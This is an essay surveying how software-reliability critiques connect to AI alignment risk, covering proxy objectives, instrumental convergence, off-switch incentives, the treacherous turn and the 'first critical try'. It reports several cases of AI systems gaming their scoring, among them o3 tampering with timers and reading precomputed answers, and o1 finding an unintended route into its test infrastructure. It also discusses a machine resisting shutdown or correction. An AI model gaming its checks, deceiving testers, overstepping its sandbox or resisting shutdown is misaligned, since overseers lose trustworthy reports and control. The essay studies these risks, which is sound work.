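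On this view, a warning system could satisfy its programmers, its buyers and the president who ordered it and still be unreliable, because all of them were mistaken about what would keep the country safe. This complaint is much broader than Parnas's, and it is hard to call it technical, since no engineer can check a program against the judgment of people twenty years in the future. But it shows that at least two of the reliability critics thought a computer could be dangerous because of what people had asked it to do.

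Smith also considered whether machines might have judgment of their own. He observed that we expect a soldier to notice when his instructions no longer fit the situation, not to carry them out perfectly, and that a court martial may punish him if he murders civilians because he was told to. Smith did not claim that building a similar sense of responsibility into computers was impossible in principle, but he thought the AI of 1985 was nowhere near it. Even if someone built a responsible computer in a thousand years, it would reason with partial models and so make mistakes. As a practical measure, he suggested using arms treaties to slow the weapons down, so that people would have time to notice another error like the moonrise false alarm.

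### A defence of proof

Peter Ladkin, who studied accidents involving computer-controlled aircraft, answered Smith about a decade later in *Limiting Program Verification*. He agreed that proving a program correct does not in general guarantee that it will do what people intend, and said that almost everyone in software engineering accepted this, including those who worked on proofs. But he objected to Smith's explanation, which seemed to rule out such a guarantee for every program.

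Ladkin argued that many specifications need no model in Smith's sense. A scale model of an aircraft is a separate object that resembles the real one only in some ways, so it makes sense to ask how well they match. But someone who counts five oranges in a bowl and then does arithmetic is reasoning about the oranges themselves, not a model of them, at least according to the philosophers of mathematics Ladkin favoured. If a program's whole task is a calculation, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, its designers can state exactly what they want and prove that the program does it, provided the hardware works.

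Ladkin also used an argument that the philosopher George Berkeley made against John Locke in the eighteenth century. On the common reading, Locke held that we perceive only ideas in our minds, which outside objects cause. Berkeley replied that we could then never find out whether the ideas resembled the objects. Likewise, Ladkin said, designers who knew the world only through models could not tell a good model from a bad one. Since they sometimes can, he concluded, they must have some direct access to the world, and nothing prevents them from describing what they find there in the specification.

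Smith wrote that every abstraction does a certain amount of violence to its subject. Ladkin thought this was wrong. Saying that a jacket is red leaves out its size and its pockets, but the statement is still true.

These arguments refute the claim that verification can never show that a program does what people want, but they are much less reassuring about a warning system. A description of a missile's radar echo may be true, as the remark about the jacket is, but a system that acts on it can still raise a false alert because the description is incomplete and also fits the moon. Smith's factoring example is also a problem for Ladkin, because the program is purely mathematical and its first two specifications were still wrong. Ladkin acknowledged that errors in the requirements of even mathematical programs can be hard to detect.

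Ladkin was more persuasive about hardware and human operators, which Smith had treated as further obstacles to proof. Designers can prove that either the hardware has failed or the system does what it should, so if it misbehaves they know to call a hardware engineer. They can also prove that an aircraft will behave properly if its crew follow the manual, and Ladkin had written parts of the Airbus A320 manual as formal logic. But no such proof protects a system against mistaken requirements. Ladkin called these the logical weak point, and he conceded that for a drug dispenser or a missile warning system, nobody may be able to establish precisely that the requirements match what people want. He and Smith therefore agreed about the machines that had prompted Smith's paper.

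### How often the requirements are to blame

Borning thought that specification was the major long-term practical barrier to reliable complex systems, and others held similar views. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* quotes Frederick Brooks, who wrote in 1987 that the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. But even if specification is the hardest part, specification errors may not cause most accidents.

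Leveson (2020), in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, made the stronger claim that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) had already treated gaps in requirements as a matter of safety. The blogger egdaylight noticed that Leveson's 2020 column closely followed Smith in holding that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. In her field, reliability means the probability that something will perform its required function for a given time under given conditions. A program can be perfectly reliable in this sense and still kill people if its required function is dangerous.

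The best-known evidence comes from *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993), which examined 87 errors in the software of the Voyager spacecraft and 122 in that of Galileo. Engineers had found these errors during testing, and all of them could have had significant or catastrophic effects. In the largest group, 52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors, the software performed a required function incorrectly. Other errors were wrong values for a limit, mismatches between the software and the rest of the spacecraft, and missing operations, such as a failure to check that incoming data were reasonable.

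Those figures alone would count against Leveson, because a program that departs from its functional requirements has a bug. But Lutz also traced each error to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely. The mismatches came mostly from poor communication between teams. The main cause of the other errors was that people had failed to recognize or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the errors with that cause, a requirement was missing. Lutz concluded that dangerous errors tend to begin in the requirements, while harmless ones more often begin in the design.

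Many of these were therefore bugs caused by misunderstanding a specification, and others were errors in the specification itself. Leveson's phrase "unsafe requirements" fits the second kind better. The engineers caught all the errors of both kinds before they could cause an accident, so the sample may understate her case. Testers who compare a program with its specification will find bugs more easily than flaws in the specification, and more of the flaws will survive into use.

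Counts of failures in use support Leveson's view, but they are less lopsided than she suggested. The British Health and Safety Executive reviewed incidents in industrial control systems and attributed 40% to requirements, 26% to hardware, 17% to how people used the system, 11% to software bugs and 6% to maintenance. Requirements were to blame about four times as often as bugs, but more than half of the incidents had a cause other than requirements. Prokop (2023), NASA's technical fellow for software, reviewed 55 software incidents in aerospace from 1962 to 2023 and attributed about 40% of the errors to missing code. Code may be missing because nobody foresaw the need for it or because a programmer forgot to write it, so only some of these cases support Leveson.

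None of these figures is a count of deaths. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie attempted one in *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), an exploratory survey of fatal accidents involving computers. He sorted the causes into physical faults, software errors and failures in the interaction between people and computers, and divided the last group into medical, military, aviation, robot and other industrial accidents. In 1988, for example, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after its tracking software displayed what *Software Horror Stories*, a university's list of such cases, calls cryptic and misleading output. An engineer might say that the display worked as specified and the crew misread it, while Leveson might say that the requirements should have covered how a frightened crew would read it. Both may be right, so the share of deaths blamed on requirements depends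 partly on whether requirements include the design of displays and procedures.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a harder case for Leveson, who investigated it with Clark Turner. *An Investigation of Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed or seriously injured patients. The university's list attributes them to a race condition, a programming error in which two tasks run at once and the result depends on which finishes first. This is clearly a bug, but Leveson could still say that a machine able to give a lethal dose should have been required to check the dose independently. That is good advice, but one can say something similar after almost any accident. If every bug that hurts someone also counts as a missing requirement, her claim becomes true by definition.

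Accident reports often lack the evidence to show whether flawed requirements or bugs were the cause. In a study of spacecraft losses, Leveson found that several official reports had blamed the software without investigating how it was developed. The available counts support the claim that flawed requirements cause a large share of software accidents, probably more than bugs do, but not that they cause "virtually all" of them.

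They also suggest that a perfect method of proof would have prevented roughly the 11% of incidents in the British sample that came from bugs. Supporters of more rigorous methods need not dispute this. In her column, Leveson accused a National Academies report on dependable software of putting the design first and leaving the requirements until later. Jackson, Millett and Thomas, who had edited the report, replied that it recommended letting the safety requirements shape the design from the start and building the system so that engineers can argue convincingly that it is safe. Leveson reread the report, agreed that she had been mistaken and apologized.

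### Flaws that the program does not look for

The reliability critics knew that a machine could follow its instructions perfectly and cause a disaster. But in their examples, nothing inside the machine exploits the flaw in its instructions. The omission in the Thule specification did no harm until the moon rose in view of the radar. The traffic lights failed to detect bicycles because bicycles contain too little iron, and would have failed to detect them whether this made traffic better or worse.

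The factoring program comes closest to an exception, since it does search for a pair of numbers that fits. But it stops at the first pair that satisfies the specification, without comparing possible answers or choosing one that is easier for it and worse for the programmer. It returns 1 and 14 only because it starts with 1. If it had started with 2, it would have given the programmer the answer she wanted, and she might not have discovered her mistake for years.

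Parnas expected the Soviet Union, not the shield's own software, to search deliberately for weaknesses in the missile shield. The software would have kept applying its rules to whatever appeared in the sky.

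## How a capable system with the wrong goal leads to disaster

The rationalist writers worried about machines that search for high scores, because the search can find any weakness that raises the score when exploited.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an early version of the argument in a list of ways that humanity might suddenly go extinct. He ranked them roughly by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation that someone shuts down. His example doesn't need a software bug, despite the words "badly programmed". People tell a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Its makers had mistaken a subgoal for the final goal. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced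 Artificial Intelligence*, called the ethical issues of machines far more capable than people "quite distinct" from those of existing automation and information systems.

This disaster happens only when four conditions hold together. The makers have left something important out of the goal, and the machine searches widely enough to find a plan they didn't expect. Taking resources and avoiding interruption help it achieve the goal, and it is capable enough to do both.

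### What the goal leaves out

Engineers can't fully specify what people want, so they give a machine a proxy objective, a measure that stands in for it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives two examples. If users press a reward button whenever an AI pleases them, the AI may fill the solar system with storage for an ever-larger reward total. If its makers train it to make people smile, it may fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

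In Yudkowsky's view, a longer list of rules would not solve the problem. Suppose that what people want is the sum of 245 separate things, U₁ to U₂₄₅, and programmers give an AI rough copies of the first ten. The copies will be slightly wrong, but the larger loss comes from U₁₁ to U₂₄₅, which the AI will disregard completely. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. Yudkowsky admitted that human psychology doesn't consist of such a sum.

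Yudkowsky's alternative was to have the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This is close to Borning's standard of what we should have intended, but Yudkowsky hoped to turn it into a program. He conceded that the task might be impossible or the question badly defined.

Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished technical failure from philosophical failure in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Oxford University Press published the final chapter in 2008. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the programmers build what they meant to build, but it is the wrong thing. His example was an AI programmed to bring about communism, or any other political system its makers believed would make people happy. If they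 were wrong, the AI would still pursue that system, because they had made the system its goal and left out people's happiness.

Yudkowsky's example of a technical failure was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Machines would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and would be rewarded for causing it. Yudkowsky compared this with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks. They used 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and the network then classified another 100 correctly. When the Pentagon tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks.

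Yudkowsky warned that the story might be apocryphal, so it is better as an illustration of the danger than as evidence for it. A network trained to recognize smiling people might also give a high score to a microscopic picture of a smile. While an AI guided by that network is weak, it can get smiles only by helping people, and its makers will think the training has worked. Once it is powerful enough to make trillions of these pictures, the network will give them high scores too.

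The programmers misunderstood what the network had learned, but calling this a bug would be misleading. They may have written every line correctly, and they had no specification of a smiling person to compare the trained network against. Yudkowsky thought the border between his two categories was thin, because people often need deep technical understanding before they can work out what they want.

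Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. By then Hibbard had also replaced his proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement would help teach the machine what happiness was. These are fair objections to the comparison with tanks. But the argument requires only that the improved measure still differ from happiness in some situations, and that the machine be able to bring those situations about.

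Yudkowsky argued that knowing what its makers meant would change an AI's behaviour only if they had successfully built it to act on that knowledge. He was answering the objection that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would surely know that nobody had wanted smiley faces. Programmers do not hand an AI its code to check for mistakes, he replied, because the code is the AI. Bostrom made the same reply in *Superintelligence*. An IEET summary of the book explains that he called such failures "perverse instantiation", meaning that a machine achieves a harmless-sounding goal in a way its makers would hate. One of his examples was a machine that makes people smile by paralysing their facial muscles.

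Current language models usually understand ordinary requests, and their makers train them to act on what people mean, so they are not much like a genie that grants wishes too literally. They may still lack the goal their makers intended, since a system could learn to produce answers that people approve of without learning to produce good ones.

### Choosing the highest score

Yudkowsky defined an optimization process as a system that hits small targets in large spaces of possibilities. When a friend drives you through an unfamiliar city to the airport, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict where you will arrive. A strong chess player's moves are also hard to predict, but the result is not. A capable machine is useful because it can find plans that its makers could not have found, but for the same reason they cannot check all its plans in advance.

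Suppose a machine compares 1,000 plans. Each has a true value to people, V, which the machine cannot see. It sees only a score, S = V + E, where E is an error. Suppose also that V and E are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is about 3.24 on average, so the average score of the winning plan is

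3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6

V and E vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a plan's score. The winning plan is therefore worth only about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of its score is error. The machine picked a plan whose error happened to be large and positive, because such plans score well, but it did not make the errors any larger.

The people who use this machine will be disappointed, but they are still much better off than with a random plan, which is worth zero on average. In this example, a more competent machine, which searches more plans, would help them more. The best of a million plans would score about 6.9 and be worth about 3.4.

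It stops doing so if very large errors are much more common than very large true values. Suppose the errors follow a distribution with a heavier tail, such as Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. About one plan in 200 then has an error above 10, while fewer than one in a hundred billion trillion has a true value that high. A plan that scores 27, a typical winning score among 1,000 plans, almost certainly does so because of a huge error, and its true value could be almost anything in the ordinary range. The winner's true value averages about 0.12. Searching a million plans produces a far higher winning score but lowers that average to about 0.004.

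Real errors may not have such heavy tails. In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso examined several reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found errors consistent with lighter tails. Other measures may have heavier-tailed errors, particularly if a machine can tamper with the measurement.

Even the heavy-tailed example ends with an ordinary plan rather than a deadly one, because its errors are unrelated to what people need. For a catastrophe, raising the score must harm people. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this possibility in 2020. Suppose people need ten things that all use the same limited resources, and the score counts nine of them. Any resources used for the tenth could raise the score if used for the others, so the highest-scoring plan gives the tenth as little as possible. A weak machine may be unable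 to divert much. A stronger one will divert more, and people will suffer badly if the tenth thing is food or clean air.

When a system has the wrong goal, greater competence makes the outcome worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people can do better if they update the score the machine optimizes over time. The danger is much greater if the machine can stop them from doing so.

### The chess robot and its off switch

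In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself, preserve its goals and acquire resources, whatever its makers had asked it to do. When he presented the argument at a conference the following March, his example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess (transcript in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009).

The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so plans that keep it running score higher. If someone changed its goal, its later choices would be worse by its present goal, so plans that prevent the change also score higher. More computing power would improve its play, and it might get some by breaking into other machines. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors. None of this requires the robot to fear death or love money. Stuart Russell,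 another computer scientist, explained in Scientific American that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence, because machines with very different final goals have reason to take many of the same steps. To see why, suppose a machine can finish in any one of 100 states, one of which is being switched off, and its goal ranks the states at random. Only one goal in 100 will rank being off first. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind. The calculation depends on drawing goals at random, though, and engineers don't choose goals that way. They could build a machine that ranks shutdown highly whenever its operators ask for it.

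Omohundro described the drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he mentioned some exceptions. For instance, a machine might benefit from changing its own goals if it could deter an enemy by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting the enemy know. He doubted that simple barriers would work. If engineers blocked a machine's access to its own code, it would treat the block as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build a second program to do what it could not.

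In 2017, Russell and three colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, described a more useful exception to the claim that almost any goal favours avoiding correction. If a machine is unsure what people want and treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad, it may achieve more of what people want by allowing it. This advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain that it knows better, or if the person often makes mistakes. Engineers must also build the uncertainty in correctly.

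Omohundro also considered a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its goal is to make that count as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number directly. He thought engineers could avoid this by defining the goal as what they wanted to happen in the world. But to do so, they would have to describe chess games, or happiness, in terms of the machine's picture of the world, and Smith had argued in 1985 that such pictures always leave things out.

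Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) rejected the whole argument. It argued that an optimization algorithm has no use or meaning outside the search space its designers defined. An ordinary chess program compares only legal moves on a board, and running it on a faster computer will not add actions involving its power plug to that search.

That is true of ordinary chess programs, though Omohundro's example makes it easy to forget. He assumed a system that can predict how its actions will affect the world, including itself. Years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) still seemed puzzled that clever people argued with him, and wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. But his critics can accept the logic and still deny that it applies to a given machine. It applies better to a system that can write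 programs, send messages and spend money than to one that can only play chess.

### The first critical attempt

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky recalled the question he had asked when he first took the problem seriously: "What if the programmers don't get it right on the first try?" If a machine will not let anybody change its goal, its makers cannot rely on fixing the goal later, so they must make the machine correctable before it becomes too powerful for them to change.

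Eliezer Yudkowsky's central argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is that engineers must align the first dangerous AI on their first attempt. The paper is a long list of reasons for expecting disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. As long as an AI is too weak to defeat humanity, its makers can survive their mistakes and learn from them. Above some level of capability, a misaligned system could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. Engineers may have aligned thousands of weaker systems by then, but they can experiment safely only below that level, and their methods must work the first time they are used above it.

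The problem may still be solvable in principle. Yudkowsky thought that if people received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that had turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But without such a textbook, researchers normally have to try ideas that fail before they find the ones that work.

The argument resembles Parnas's objection that the missile shield's first realistic test would be a nuclear war, but for Yudkowsky the system being tested is also changing. The 2006 draft had already distinguished between an early stage, when the programmers are cleverer than the AI and can alter its code, and a later stage, when it could resist them. A goal that seemed to work in the first stage might fail in the second because the AI has new ways of achieving it.

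The change could also come quickly. The draft compared AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements. If the average is 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely. A tiny difference in design could therefore determine whether a machine's makers can study it for years or quickly lose control of it. But nobody had measured this average for AI, and it can't be inferred from the behavior of uranium.

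Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, published a reply within weeks of *AGI Ruin*. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt but disputed that they can learn little about it beforehand. Researchers can deliberately create small examples of deception or reward-seeking in weaker systems and see which remedies work. This may make the final jump to a dangerous system much smaller, though it doesn't remove it. The size of the reduction depends on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, which people can't be sure of until they have built the stronger ones.

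Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compared AI with three fields in which engineers already struggle. Repair crews cannot reach a space probe after launch, and space agencies have lost several despite careful tests. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, as the one at Chernobyl did in 1986. In computer security, attackers search for the rare inputs that a programmer overlooked. They argued that a superintelligence would combine these difficulties.

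The comparisons to space probes and nuclear reactors are good evidence that clever, well-funded engineers fail under such conditions, but they do not show that failure is almost certain. Many probes have reached their destinations, and most reactors have never had a serious accident. Engineers could also learn from earlier losses, which Yudkowsky and Soares say will not be possible this time. Their claim depends on the first serious failure killing everyone, and the lost probes and Chernobyl are not evidence that it would.

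The book also uses Chernobyl to illustrate how people ignore catastrophic risks. *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a review from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, claims the expertise to assess only this part of the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Chernobyl and the Titanic as disasters that people struggled to believe in even after they had begun. Such disbelief may explain why companies would take a reckless chance on a dangerous machine, but it is not evidence of whether the machine would be misaligned.

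### Systems without a single goal

The machine described so far judges every plan by a single goal. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned this picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, such as designing circuits, translating documents and helping to develop new AI. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources. An AI that designs bridges could search an enormous number of designs and still have no plans for what happens after an engineer receives the drawings. People could use superhuman AI services in nearly every field without building a superhuman agent.

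Omohundro had argued that systems would become more unified because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will spend time and money travelling in circles. An AI that can improve itself therefore has an incentive to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, a perfectly consistent agent behaves as if it were maximizing the average value of a single measure.

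Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that this theorem proves less than it seems to, because one can describe any behaviour as maximizing something. A robot that only twitches is perfectly consistent if its measure rewards twitching, and it has no reason to take over the world. The theorem supports Omohundro's argument only if the measure concerns lasting results in the world, which the theorem does not guarantee. Researchers have since tried to measure how consistently real models pursue such results.

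A simpler economic argument is a better reply to Drexler. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that customers would want AI systems to act on their own, because an AI that only gives advice has to wait for people. He also argued that systems able to choose their own actions would learn better. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Drexler's services may remain useful, but companies have a commercial incentive to connect them and let them decide what to do next.

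Yudkowsky and Soares add that training for difficult tasks may produce persistence. One of their examples is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the server had unexpectedly failed to start. The model found an unintended way into the system that ran the test and started the server with a command that printed the text. However, the testers had given the model this goal, and it lasted only as long as the test. The episode is evidence that capable systems find unexpected routes to a goal, but much weaker evidence that they will acquire lasting goals of their own.

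Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They thought the story of a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips, which Bostrom made famous, relied on a mistaken idea of how organizations adopt technology. They argued that an AI will have to perform reliably where less is at stake before anyone gives it control of something important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted to limit what AI systems can do, through monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, so that safety would not depend entirely on giving them the right goals.

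Self-driving cars give this view some support. Uber sold its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after one dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco in 2023. But Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor later in 2025 that people often start using AI for serious work without waiting for anyone to approve it.

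The rationalists' older reply is that a machine may behave well because it is being tested. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its real goal once its makers can no longer correct it or shut it down. A self-driving car that brakes badly in a test will probably brake badly on the road. But a long record of good behaviour from Bostrom's machine would be much weaker evidence of how it will behave later, since both an aligned system and a patient misaligned one would produce it.

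Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that leading models had already shown some deceptive behaviour but regarded it as an engineering problem that developers could work on before and after release. Yudkowsky also considers alignment an engineering problem, but he doubts that the engineers will survive their first serious mistake.

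## When an optimizer runs on faulty software or a faulty specification

In most of the rationalists' examples, the machine's own software works. Real optimizers run on the kind of software Parnas described, which has errors nobody has found yet, and the program that calculates their score usually has errors too. If a bug raises the score, the optimizer can end up triggering it every time, even if people would almost never trigger it by accident.

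### One flaw in a billion states

Suppose a program has a billion possible states, and one of them contains a flaw. Testers pick a million states at random and try them. Their chance of meeting the flaw is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. They will almost certainly miss it, but the customers probably will too. If customers use the program a million times, as haphazardly as the testers did, they also have a 0.1% chance of meeting the flaw.

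Suppose a flaw gives one state out of a billion a higher score than any other. An optimizer that could compare all the states would pick the flawed one every time, however rare it was.

Few searches can compare every state, so the flaw must also be one the search can reach. If the states are the settings of 30 on-off switches, there are just over a billion of them. If the score changes only when all 30 switches are right, the search needs about half a billion tries on average to find the flaw. But if each correct switch raises the score a little, the search can flip the switches one at a time, keep the changes that help, and find the flaw after 30 tries. An optimizer that can read the scoring program may need even fewer, because it can work out the right settings in advance.

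The same search also makes some bugs less dangerous, because it avoids flaws that lower the score. If a simulator crashes on certain designs and gives them zero, the search drops those designs, so the fault does less harm than it would to someone choosing at random. The search exploits only the bugs that raise the score, just as the search among 1,000 plans favoured plans with large positive errors.

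*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a program that learns from rewards and finds a buffer overflow in the code that calculates its reward. A buffer overflow is a bug that lets data spill into the wrong part of memory, but to the program it is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works." The program has only the reward to go by, so it cannot tell a bug in the reward code from a mistake in the reward rule. Engineers still need the distinction because they repair the two in different places. They also have to start the repair themselves, because *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that a faulty reward gives the program no incentive to correct it.

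### The aircraft that landed too well

Researchers in digital evolution have run into this problem for decades. They write a scoring rule, and a computer repeatedly copies the highest-scoring programs or designs with small random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of surprising results.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. An arriving plane hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The software should stop the plane quickly without putting too much strain on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

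This made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he examined the simulator. Numbers too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero, and the evolved software braked so violently that the simulator sometimes recorded zero force, which meant no strain and a perfect score. A person testing the simulator with sensible braking pressures would have had little reason to try a force that large.

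Karl Sims had similar trouble in the 1990s, when he evolved simulated creatures built from blocks. His simulator calculated ordinary movements well but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Some of the swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. On land, where Sims scored creatures by their average speed, they grew tall and stiff and fell over. The simulator calculated the fall correctly, but Sims had wanted them to walk. He had to fix both the bug that the swimmers exploited and the specification error that rewarded falling before he got the kinds of movement he wanted.

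Lehman and his co-authors chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were good stories, so the collection is evidence that such things happen to competent people in many laboratories, but not of how often. In most cases, the search did what the researchers wanted once they repaired the flaw. In one exception, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but the search put all the atoms in the same place, which their energy model had not ruled out. After they corrected the model, the search found a way to break a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

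### A reversed sign at OpenAI

The clearest case of a simple coding error making an optimizer work against its makers' aims comes from OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. Paid workers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicted what people would prefer, and then trained the language model to score highly on it.

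They also had to keep the language model writing English. In a trial that used an automatic judge of sentiment and no such restraint, it produced strings like "easily easily easily!" So they subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the model in training gives that text, ρ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With 5,000 of the workers' choices as training data, the method produced a model whose continuations people preferred to the original's more than 85% of the time.

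Then, while reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Text that people disliked now scored higher than text they liked. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The paper's explanation is brief, but the effect it describes is that of maximizing

−r − β log(π/ρ)

so the model looked for the text people would like least while still writing natural English.

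The instructions had told the workers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Because the sign was reversed, explicit text scored best, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after the run had ended.

This was a bug, not a specification error, and Parnas would have recognized a tiny change with an enormous effect. Many bugs damage a program's ability to do anything useful, but this one left that ability intact. The reward model could still identify what people found offensive, the training searched effectively, and the penalty kept the sentences readable. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". If the workers had been less careful about marking down explicit text, the reversed model would probably have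 written less of it.

The accident did little harm, partly because the model could only write short passages and partly because a complete reversal is obvious to anyone who reads a few of them. A reward that was wrong in only one situation in a thousand would have been much harder to notice. The researchers suggested letting any of the paid workers halt a training run that was going wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets factory workers stop the production line. That would work for GPT-2, which had no way to prevent people from halting its training.

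The same experiments contained a specification error. The researchers trained other models to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The workers preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% of the time for Reddit. But the models were mostly copying. In the news summaries, 98% of the sentences came straight from the article. The researchers had told the workers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying, and workers could judge quickly by looking mainly for copied sentences. Copying kept the summaries accurate, so this result was much better than the one from the reversed sign, but it was harder to detect because the workers rated the summaries highly.

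### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Specification gaming means scoring highly on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Reward hacking is specification gaming where the objective is a training reward, though people now often use the term for cheating on tests as well.

METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, found many cases in which o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, exploited flaws in how its work was scored. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and interfered with the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported such behaviour in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of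 those tasks o3 did it at some point in every run.

METR suggested the difference might arise because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. This would fit the example of the switches, where reading the code can replace a long search. But the research tasks may also have been harder, and METR set them up differently. The true rates of cheating could also be higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

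Sims's creatures could not have known what he wanted, but when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics chip followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also varied the instructions for another task, with 20 runs for each version. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. With so few runs, these differences may be chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

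This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a machine can understand what its makers meant without acting on it. The support is limited because o3 may have treated the tests as games that allowed unusual solutions, and on some other tasks it reliably judged that its tricks were what the user wanted. METR considered the cheating fairly harmless in itself because o3 usually described what it was doing and its programs failed in obvious ways.

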